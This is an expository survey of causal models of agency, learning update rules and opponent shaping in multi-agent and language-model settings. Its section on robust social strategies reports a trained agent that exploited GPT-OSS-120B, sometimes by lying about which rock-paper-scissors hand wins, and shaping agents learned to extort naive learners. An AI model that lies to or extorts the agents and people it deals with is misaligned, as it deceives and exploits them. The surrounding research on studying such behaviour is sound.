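Arrows therefore run from both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, opposite to the direction of the object-level chain. The mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese are determined after its choice, but the mechanisms that determine them affect how it chooses.

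Only some changes reveal this. The probability of success on the right exceeds one half by $2(p - \tfrac12)(q - \tfrac12)$, so the best direction changes only if exactly one of $p$ and $q$ crosses one half. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves right as the better choice, with a 0.55 probability of success. An experimenter who tried only that change might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is.

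### Changes an agent knows about and changes it doesn't

Suppose somebody lowers $q$ to 0.1. If the mouse learns of this before it settles on a rule, it goes left and succeeds with probability 0.70. Otherwise, it still goes right and succeeds with probability 0.30. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a *pre-policy* intervention and the second a *post-policy* intervention. To model a pre-policy intervention, one sets the mechanism variable $\tilde U$, and the arrow to $\tilde D$ passes the change on to the decision rule. To model a post-policy intervention, one alters $U$ directly and leaves $\tilde U$ alone. The distinction depends on whether the agent knows about the change when it picks its rule, not on when the change happens.

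Because it is hard to explain an intervention to a mouse, Kenton and colleagues suggest using repeated trials. For a pre-policy intervention, an experimenter can move the cheese for the whole series and record what the mouse does once it has finished learning. Moving the cheese in just one trial after that is a post-policy intervention, provided the mouse learns only from earlier trials.

The difference can be large when agents respond to one another. In a game that Hammond and colleagues analyse, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring program is told whether she went, but not whether she is hard-working. Getting the job adds 5 to her payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working or 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting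 a hard worker. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes to university, whichever type she is, and the program hires her but would reject her if she had gone.

Suppose a law makes every worker go to university. A degree then gives no information about temperament. If the program can take the law into account, it hires everyone, because hiring is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejection is worth $-0.5$. The worker then gets $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$ on average. If the program has already fixed its rule, it rejects everyone, and the worker gets $-1.5$.

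The second figure depends on the program's instruction for handling a graduate. Before the law, no one had ever triggered that instruction, so nobody could have learned it by watching the program.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also allows interventions that only some agents know about. It proves that four operations are enough to build any intervention: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable, and removing an object-level variable.

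In one of their examples, Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma. They get one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets five years and the other goes free. Somebody then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice now sees mutual cooperation as a possible equilibrium, while Bob still defects. If she tosses a coin to decide, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, so offering the reward makes the outcome worse. The example is a bit fragile, because Alice never does better by cooperating than by defecting, and she does worse if Bob defects.

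All these models require somebody to know the causal structure. The 2025 paper *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* relaxes this requirement by introducing a "causal Bayesian game", which represents uncertainty about the structure itself. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects causal models to the logics of strategic ability by showing how to turn a causal model into a concurrent game structure, the kind of model used to evaluate ATL formulas. Each transition in the game corresponds to an intervention on the agents' variables.

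### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues use mechanised models to propose a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The mouse qualifies because it would go the other way if it knew that the ice or the cheese had changed.

This definition differs from those that consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as one chosen for the purpose. But it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

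To apply the definition, Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments to find the arrows in a mechanised model. For every pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. It repeats this for every setting of the remaining variables. With only two settings per variable, the six variables in the mouse example could take 480 comparisons, and twenty variables could take about 100 million. Faster methods exist, but they usually need more assumptions.

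The algorithm also labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

- $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut $W$ off from everything it affects. This suggests that $W$ matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut $V$ off from everything it affects. This suggests that $V$ was adapting for the sake of its effects.

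The experimenter has to make these cuts as pre-policy interventions, so that any agent knows about them. In the mouse example, the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ is terminal. $U$ has no effects to cut, and the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected its position. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

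The test of cutting off $V$ excludes things that change for no further purpose. For example, a rock might expand on hot days and block a pipe, but it would expand just as much if the pipe weren't there.

Another algorithm uses the arrow labels to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility (something an agent wants for its own sake) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A third algorithm does the reverse, turning a diagram of a game into a mechanised diagram with labelled arrows.

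Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game if five assumptions hold:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and includes at least one of each.
- Agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch between equally good rules without a reason.
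- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

They also prove that converting a game to a mechanised diagram and back returns the original game. Converting a mechanised diagram to a game and back returns the original diagram only if the diagram comes from a game that satisfies the assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism also has an incoming terminal arrow.

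The equilibrium assumption is very strong, since real learning systems often adapt imperfectly. Kenton and colleagues note that the procedure can find decisions under weaker conditions. The agent's policy must be able to respond to the experimenter's changes, and the diagram must include something the agent cares about. Under these conditions, however, the procedure may also mistake other variables for decisions.

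The assumption about connected groups also excludes some important cases. If a robot and the person it assists share a utility, the procedure returns one agent instead of two. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects only another agent's payoff. Such an agent might still benefit if the other agent adjusted to its decision rule, but the assumptions rule out agents that exploit this.

### The actor and the critic

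Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a confusing case from reinforcement learning, the *actor-critic* system. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. In the simplest version, the action $A$ leads to a state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's objective is to maximise the predicted reward $Y = Q(A)$, where $Q$ is the critic's list of predictions. The critic's objective is to maximise $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the prediction is correct.

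The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one can draw this system with the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable. The usual method of analysing incentives then implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's predictions to $W$. But the system clearly learns to obtain reward.

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and an experimenter swaps their effects. If she holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action, because the critic still predicts a higher reward for it. If she lets the critic adapt, its predictions change and the actor's choice changes with them. So there is an arrow from $\tilde S$ to the critic's decision rule but none to the actor's, which responds only through the critic. The procedure identifies two agents, an actor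 whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Christiano's diagram was wrong because it left out the actor.

Neither agent is maximising the reward, however. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram, with only the action, state and reward, in which a single agent does seek reward. They call it accurate but less detailed. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) object that Kenton and colleagues give no argument for this, and try to supply one. They use *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more complex one. Roughly, intervening in the simple model must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the complex one. They argue that the one-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent game, so the actor and critic together count as a collective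 agent that maximises reward.

If this is right, there is no single correct number of agents in the system. This matters for safety because a group of AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how far different voting mechanisms turn a group of voters into a collective agent.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism variable an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if it always responds as the relation requires. They point out that anything is then an agent relative to a constant utility function, because every response is equally good. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock of fixed size but not one that expands in the heat, which still plays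 a best response to a constant utility. The tests for terminal arrows are still needed to exclude the second rock.

A thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If an engineer changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different one. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent under the same definition.

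Kenton and colleagues treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen and no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

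A frozen policy can still react to what it observes. Suppose a trained mouse can see the cheese and always heads towards it. When the cheese moves, the mouse's action changes but its decision rule stays the same. The rule also stays the same if the ice gets worse and $p$ drops to 0.25, so the mouse still heads for the cheese but now usually ends up on the wrong side.

Many people would say this mouse was pursuing the cheese all along. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy by how well a goal predicts what the policy does, so it would give the mouse's original policy the highest possible score. The paper also criticises Kenton and colleagues' method for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for requiring somebody to label the mechanism variables by hand.

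The choice of variables affects which ones count as decisions. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the blueprint for a thermometer affects the finished thermometer and hence whether its readings are correct. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, because its mechanism now includes the designer's choices. Similarly, a modeller could leave training out of the diagram but let the policy retrain whenever she changes the environment. The policy would then look like an agent, although the training process does the adapting.

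### The dispute over the word "agent"

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether to call trained networks agents. Some prefer "policy", because a network with fixed weights and a fixed way of sampling its outputs is just a mapping from observations to probabilities. They think "agent" implies that the network plans towards goals, and researchers have to study how it works to find out whether it does. Others would keep the textbook term and explain, where necessary, that a reinforcement-learning agent may do no more than react to situations. They think changing such a widely used word would be very disruptive.

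The word "policy" can be confusing too. The board-game program AlphaZero contains a "policy network", which helps guide a search through possible moves. The program as a whole also has a policy in the general sense, because it maps positions to moves, but that policy can differ a lot from the policy network's output.

The dispute is mostly about how a network computes its actions, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent concerns whether the policy would adapt. A frozen chess program that searches ahead is planning, but if the rules of chess changed, it would keep planning with the old ones. Someone who reserves "agent" for planners would call this program an agent, but Kenton and colleagues would not. They would instead apply the term to a training process that merely reinforces rewarded moves, because it would produce a different policy under the new rules even though it does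 no planning.

### Frozen networks that adapt

Some networks can change their behavior during an episode even though their weights are frozen. Suppose such a network controls the mouse for 100 rounds and remembers what happened in each. It learned in training to go right at first, but $p$ is now 0.25. After repeatedly missing the cheese, it switches to going left. It is not obvious whether its policy has adapted.

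If the modeller uses one mechanism variable for the policy over all 100 rounds, changing the ice changes the history but not the policy. The policy is a function from histories to actions, and from the start it included going left after enough failures. If the modeller instead treats each round as a separate play, the decision rule in the later rounds depends on the ice, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ and the network can count as an agent.

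Kenton and colleagues use the round-by-round approach for a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns which gives the most reward. They start with two rounds, each with its own decision rule, and the rule in round 2 depends on the choice and reward in round 1. They then remove the events of round 1 from the diagram, which leaves a direct arrow from the mechanism behind the reward to the decision rule in round 2, and merge the two rounds into one. The arrow is terminal, so the choice counts as a decision and the reward as its utility.

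A bandit algorithm's code normally stays the same while it runs, as do a frozen network's weights, so it would be inconsistent to call the algorithm an agent but not a frozen network that learns from its rewards equally well. Kenton and colleagues' claim that frozen policies are generally not agents seems right only for policies that can't use earlier rounds to learn what their actions do.

Using one variable for the whole episode is the same step as describing tit-for-tat followed by a switch as a single strategy, grim trigger. The merged diagram is more useful for predicting how the network will eventually behave if someone changes the ice, but it doesn't show how many rounds the network needs to adjust. The whole-episode diagram is better for asking what training produced, because the network could already adjust when training ended.

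*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and ranks adaptation, from lowest to highest, as contextual, parametric or reflective. A network with frozen weights that learns from its recent history presumably adapts contextually, while a system that updates its weights adapts parametrically.

Language models raise the same problem, and Jørgensen and colleagues discuss agents built from them as a possible application of their framework, whose mechanism variables can hold the parameters of a neural network. If a language model's weights are its decision rule, then a prompt is part of what the model observes, and a new prompt changes its actions but not its policy. But a company may give the model the same instructions in every conversation. One could reasonably include these in the decision rule, and editing them would then change the policy without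 retraining.

Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have different consequences. An experimenter can tell people about such a change, and she can tell a language model too. For instance, she could write in the prompt that two of the model's tools have swapped functions. If the model then swaps how it uses them, it has done what a person would do, even though its weights are frozen. She would also need to vary the goal and the tools' functions, to check that the model responds to the consequences and not just to the wording of the prompt.

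## Learning rules that change a strategy

While engineers train a neural network, its weights change after each batch of experience, and its policy changes with them. This change follows a rule of its own. If $\theta_k$ is the present strategy and $h_k$ the latest experience, an *update rule* $U$ gives the next strategy:

$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, h_k).$$

For example, a prisoner's dilemma player might use tit-for-tat for a whole match, then switch to always defecting if she averaged less than 2 points a round. She uses tit-for-tat to choose each move and a separate update rule to decide when to stop using that strategy.

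### Acting and updating

This player acts once a round but updates only once a match. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the same arrangement for reinforcement learning. Its agents keep a fixed policy throughout an episode, which is one complete run of the game, and learn only between episodes. Foerster, Chen and colleagues compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose owner collects data from the road and periodically sends out a new policy.

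When an agent updates its strategy less often than it acts, it is easy to say when the strategy changed, because every action falls between two updates. This is harder if the agent updates after every action, since no sequence of actions then comes from a single strategy. It is also harder if other players are learning, because an agent's actions then affect what they learn as well as the current episode, and the agent can choose actions to influence their updates. A third difficulty is that some networks adapt during an episode while their weights stay fixed.

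*Policy gradient* methods are a common family of update rules. After an episode, the agent changes its parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta \sum_t \gamma^t\,(R_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onward, $b$ is a baseline such as the usual reward in that situation, $\delta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely. The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than usual and less likely to repeat ones that turned out worse.

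Suppose a player cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and starts at $\theta = 0$, a probability of one half. She cooperates and does 2 better than her baseline. The gradient of the log-probability of cooperating is $\tfrac12$, so with $\delta = 0.1$ her $\theta$ rises by $0.1 \times 2 \times \tfrac12 = 0.1$, and her probability of cooperating rises to about 0.525. After enough steps like this, she will gradually come to cooperate almost always.

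### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning procedures in game theory, each player assumes that the other draws moves from some fixed distribution. She estimates it from the other's past moves and plays whatever is best on average against the estimate. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, count the starting belief as one observation, which gives the update

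$$\hat\pi_{k+1} = \hat\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+2}\,(e_{a_k} - \hat\pi_k).$$

Here $\hat\pi_k$ is the belief before round $k$, counting from 0, and $e_{a_k}$ puts all the probability on the move the other player made.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Suppose each starts out believing that the other will show heads with probability 0.6. Fictitious play then produces these moves:

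| Round | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11–15 | 16–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | T | H | H | T |
| Player 2 | T | T | H | H | T | T |

The players keep cycling through the same four combinations, staying longer each time. Their beliefs approach one half, as a theorem guarantees for zero-sum games. But neither player ever randomises, and both use the same rule in every round.

Sometimes even the beliefs keep cycling. Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions for each player in which fictitious play never settles down.

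### Hawks and doves

Update rules can also apply to a whole population. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth $V = 2$. A hawk fights for it and a dove doesn't. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by $C = 4$, so each gets $(V-C)/2 = -1$ on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 1 each.

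*Replicator dynamics* makes a strategy spread if it earns more than the population average. If $x$ is the share of hawks, $f_H$ their average payoff and $\bar f$ the average payoff of the whole population, then

$$\dot x = x\,(f_H - \bar f).$$

With a hawk share of 0.2, a hawk gets $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.4$ and a dove gets $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The population average is $0.2 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.92$, so the hawk share grows at a rate of $0.2 \times (1.4 - 0.92) = 0.096$. As hawks spread, they meet each other more often. At a hawk share of 0.5, both types get 0.5 and the share stops changing, and above 0.5 the share falls.

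If hawks and doves pass their type on to their offspring, hawks become more common by having more offspring, and no animal ever changes its strategy. The same equation holds if individuals instead imitate each other, so one cannot tell from the hawk share over time whether any individual changed strategy. Suppose that, once per unit of time on average, each individual looks at a random member of the population and, if that member's type earns more, copies it with a probability equal to the difference in payoff. At a hawk share of 0.2, a dove looks at a hawk with probability 0.2 and then copies it with probability 0.6. Doves make up 0.8 of the population, so the hawk share grows at a rate of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.096$ per unit of time.

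How often individuals reconsider their strategy can depend on which strategy they are using. In an example from *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (Kara and Martins, 2021), people run machines with a part that eventually fails, and they choose a supplier each time they replace it. Those who buy the least reliable part therefore get the most chances to change. Kara and Martins give conditions under which such a population still converges to the Nash equilibria. In Hawk-Dove, if doves reconsidered half as often, the hawk share would grow at only 0.048 when it was 0.2. It would still settle at 0.5, because at that share nobody gains by copying the other type.

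### When simple rules settle down

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied players who know only their own preferences and everybody's last move, and who use the same learning rule at all times. They proved that no such rule leads to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one.

The exceptions are rare in one sense. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, draw a graph of each game, with a point for every combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player can move to a best response. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and arrows lead from every other point to every pure equilibrium. They prove that when there are many players compared with the number of actions each one has, the share of unconnected games is at most $e^{-cn}$ among games with a pure equilibrium and no ties in the players' preferences, where $n$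 is the number of players and $c$ is a positive constant.

In a connected game, players reach an equilibrium if each of them, in each period, randomly either plays a best response or repeats their last action. Without the repetition, they could keep adjusting to each other forever, like two people walking towards each other who both step aside at the same moment and are still in each other's way. If each sometimes stays put, eventually only one of them moves and they can pass.

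Johnston and colleagues' theorem does not cover matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, and it does not establish how long convergence takes. It also weights every possible set of preferences equally, which may be a poor guide to the games people care about. Under that weighting, games without best-response cycles are vanishingly rare, yet they include the potential games that economists have studied intensively. If the number of players is fixed while the number of actions grows, the share of connected games does not approach 1.

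Convergence can also depend on how players evaluate uncertain payoffs. In two-player games where one player has only two actions, ordinary fictitious play converges except in degenerate cases. Liang and colleagues found a game with two actions for one player and three for the other in which a continuous-time version can fail to converge. It fails because the player with two actions judges each action by the average of its worst outcomes rather than all its outcomes.

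Settling down isn't necessarily good for the players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent policy-gradient learners usually settle on mutual defection.

### Learning that allows for the other's learning

A naive learner improves its policy as if the other player's policy will stay the same. Foerster and colleagues' rule, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), instead assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive learning step, and takes account of how the agent's own policy affects that step. If $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the players' expected rewards, player 1's update is

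$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 .$$

The first term is the naive update. The second is LOLA's correction, in which $\eta$ is the opponent's step size. The correction's last factor measures how a change in player 1's policy would alter the opponent's next step, and $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much that would benefit player 1.

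In a single round of matching pennies, LOLA's correction makes the players spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Player 1's expected payoff is $4uv$ and player 2's is $-4uv$. A naive step adds $4\delta v$ to $u$ and subtracts $4\delta u$ from $v$, so the players spiral outwards. Each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + 16\delta^2$, or 1.16 if $\delta = 0.1$. LOLA's correction adds $-16\delta\eta u$ to player 1's step and $-16\delta\eta v$ to player 2's, which pulls both back towards one half. Player 1, for example, avoids favouring heads because the opponent would learn to exploit it. If $\eta$ is also 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 0.87.

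Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in repeated games with policies that depend only on the last round. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $-1$ if both cooperate and $-2$ if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player $-3$. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners averaged $-1.06$ per round and pairs of naive learners $-1.98$. On a measure of how often agents played tit-for-tat, LOLA learners scored 81.0% and naive learners 20.8%, although the naive learners' payoffs show that they almost always defected. In matching pennies, LOLA reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and naive learning never did.

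LOLA players assume that their opponent is naive, which is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) criticises this inconsistency and reports that it can lead to "arrogant" behaviour, in which agents try to shape others without adapting to being shaped themselves. Foerster and colleagues found no advantage in thinking one step further ahead. A second-order learner, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, got $-1.17$ against a LOLA learner, whereas two LOLA learners got $-1.04$ each. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to fix the method, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

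*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains why learners that maximize only their own reward can learn to cooperate. The best approach against a naive learner is extortion, which means making cooperation more rewarding than defection for the other player while taking most of the gains. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Agents therefore learned to cooperate in groups that contained both naive and learning-aware players, but groups of only learning-aware players remained in mutual defection.

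This also explains why LOLA's players can do worse when they look further ahead. If they look only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is itself an extorter, and the players cooperate. If they look many steps ahead, the simulated opponent has become an ordinary naive learner, so both players try to extort each other and do badly.

### Shaping language models

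The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it isn't practical for language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead update the two players at different intervals. They trained two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One copy updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the *shaper*, updated only after every five episodes and was trained to maximise its total reward over all five. It could therefore learn how its moves in one episode changed its opponent in the next.

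Two naive copies ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each per round. After training with a shaper, the naive copy earned only 0.10 and the shaper 3.96, averaged over five training runs. The naive copy would have earned more by always defecting. Perhaps it didn't learn this because it cooperated so consistently by the end that it almost never tried defection, and a policy-gradient learner learns only from actions it takes. Giving a naive copy a fuller record of the game wasn't enough to make it a shaper. The same method raised each player's reward from 1.30 to 3.96 in a stag hunt, where players do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely settle for a hare.

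Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from every family they tested greedy, even where the models had started out fairly cooperative. They then used a rule called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage*, $A_t$, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from that point. Naive training reinforces player 1's action in proportion to $A^1_t$, whereas Advantage Alignment uses

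$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k .$$

The sum is large if things have recently gone well for player 1. Suppose the sum is 2 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. An action that hurts player 1 by one unit and helps player 2 by one unit gets $-1 + 2 = 1$, so training reinforces it. If the sum is $-2$, the same action gets $-3$ and training discourages it. The rule thus rewards players for returning good treatment and punishing bad treatment.

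Piche and colleagues also removed the added term by setting $\beta$ to 0. The table gives the average rewards from three training runs in the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, players divide items they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they divide coins and can message each other about what the coins are worth to them.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
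|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the added term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

In another experiment, new agents trained against fixed opponents. An agent facing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which of two rock-paper-scissors hands wins. Agents facing a model trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate. But two of eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed in all three runs with a model from another family. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, which a competitor might not want to share.

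### Adaptation with fixed weights

A network with frozen weights, like the one that learned to send the mouse left, can adapt during an episode if an outer training process has prepared it to do so. This is the idea behind *meta-reinforcement learning*. The outer process trains the network on many different tasks or opponents, without telling it which one it faces. In each episode the network updates a memory $m$ and acts on it:

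$$m_{t+1} = g_\theta(m_t, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the network observes at time $t$. Since the weights $\theta$ are fixed, anything the network learns during the episode has to be stored in $m$. In a language model, the text in the context window serves as $m$.

Suppose half of a player's opponents always cooperate and half play tit-for-tat. She defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the opponent retaliates in round 2, she cooperates from then on; otherwise she defects from then on. With the usual payoffs, this strategy earns 48 over ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator and 29 against tit-for-tat, whereas constant cooperation earns 30 against either. Training that rewards high scores could produce a network that tests its opponents this way.

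*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of adaptation to produce cooperation without separate naive and learning-aware players. The networks played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning network and half against a simple player whose responses to the last round were chosen at random and then kept fixed. They had to work out from play alone which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten training runs, the networks learned to cooperate with each other.

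Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages, first training a network only against the simple players. It learned to find the best response to each within an episode. When they froze this network and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort it, because an opponent can influence how an adaptive player behaves. Two extorters trained against each other moved towards cooperation. Each network was therefore a naive learner within an episode and a learning-aware one between episodes.

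Cooperation disappeared when the researchers told the networks whom they were playing, which suggests that having to infer the opponent's strategy was essential. It also disappeared when the networks trained only against each other. For one of the two training methods, this second result is harder to interpret because the change also removed some initial training on games between simple players. These results come from small networks in a single game, so they are weak evidence that language models would learn to cooperate in the same way.

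### Strategies held in text

A language model can also follow a strategy written in its prompt. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to reciprocate, and it played roughly tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the bargaining games. So a model can follow a written strategy in a simple game and still fail to apply it in a more complicated one.

An agent can also write and revise such instructions itself. After each match, it might add a line such as "this opponent forgives one defection" to a note, then read the note before the next match. The note is then the current strategy, and the model, together with its instructions for revising the note, is the update rule. A person can read every version of the note, which is much easier than comparing two sets of weights.

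The note may not control what the agent does. If the agent can also see the transcript of past matches, it may adapt to that and write the note as an afterthought. To find out, an experimenter could give the same model the same transcripts but prevent it from revising its note. If its play adapts just as well, the adaptation doesn't depend on revising the note. She could also swap two agents' notes and see whether their behaviour swaps too.

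### One long strategy again

The redescription of a switch as one longer strategy also works for learners. Take a learner with starting strategy $\theta_0$ that has completed episodes $h_0, \ldots, h_{k-1}$ and is now part of the way through another, with history $h$. Its behaviour is

$$\sigma(h_0,\ldots,h_{k-1},h) = \pi_{\theta_k}(h),$$

where one gets $\theta_k$ by applying the update rule once for each completed episode. Like a splice of two strategies, $\sigma$ is itself a strategy. Foerster and colleagues accordingly remark that a learning agent amounts to a policy with unlimited memory.

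Meulemans and colleagues turned this into a training method. They treat the opponents' learning rules as part of a larger game that lasts many episodes. Their agent uses a single policy both to play and to shape its opponents, rather than a separate policy for each, and that policy takes the whole record of the game as input.

The record has to include whatever causes the change, as with any such redescription. Foerster and colleagues' policy-gradient learners used 4,000 parallel games for each update, so the history of one game doesn't determine the next policy. Meulemans and colleagues had to build their larger game out of whole batches for much the same reason.

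Even when the long strategy is available, a strategy plus an update rule is usually a much shorter description of a learner. A policy that depends on the last round of the prisoner's dilemma takes five numbers, and a policy-gradient rule takes one more line. A full table for a single 100-round match would have about $5 \times 10^{59}$ entries, and the obvious way to compress it is to write down the update rule.

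The update rule also helps predict what happens if payoffs change. Suppose injuries in the Hawk-Dove game become twice as harmful, so that $C$ rises from 4 to 8. Under replicator dynamics, the hawk share would fall from 0.5 to $V/C = 0.25$. A record of the population's behaviour at $C = 4$ doesn't support any such prediction without a theory of why the population behaved that way. The complete long strategy would contain the answer if its histories included payoffs, but nobody could infer that part from past behaviour alone.

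Engineers can change an update rule without changing the starting strategy. Piche and colleagues set one coefficient to zero, left the starting model alone, and got agents that defected instead of cooperating. Describing this change in terms of the long strategy, as one enormous function replacing another, hides the fact that the two differ in a single term. This kind of intervention is harder on a network that learns during an episode, like those of Weis and colleagues. An experimenter can erase the network's memory at any point, but its learning rule is somewhere in the same weights that determine how it plays. To change that rule, she would probably have to retrain the network, which could also change its starting strategy.

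## Agents that can rewrite their own policy

A policy-gradient learner changes its policy after every episode, using an update rule that its engineers fixed in advance. An agent that can edit its own code has more control, because changing its policy is one of its possible actions. Whether and how it does so depends on how it values a future in which it will act differently.

### Planning as if one will never change

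In most theories of rational choice, the agent's policy stays fixed while the world changes around it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and can ignore the possibility that the game will change him. A robot, by contrast, is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it, and its actions can alter its own parts, deliberately or by accident.

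The assumption causes mistakes even in ordinary life. Suppose a woman has ten days to file her tax return. Filing will take as long on the last day as on the first, and she expects to be just as willing to do it then, so she sees no harm in waiting. But each postponement strengthens her habit of putting things off. If each one carries a 5% chance that she never files, nine postponements give her a 37% chance of missing the deadline.

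An observer could still describe her behaviour with one long strategy that includes the growing habit. That description doesn't help her, because she wrongly predicts her future actions from the way she decides today.

### Choosing the next policy with every action

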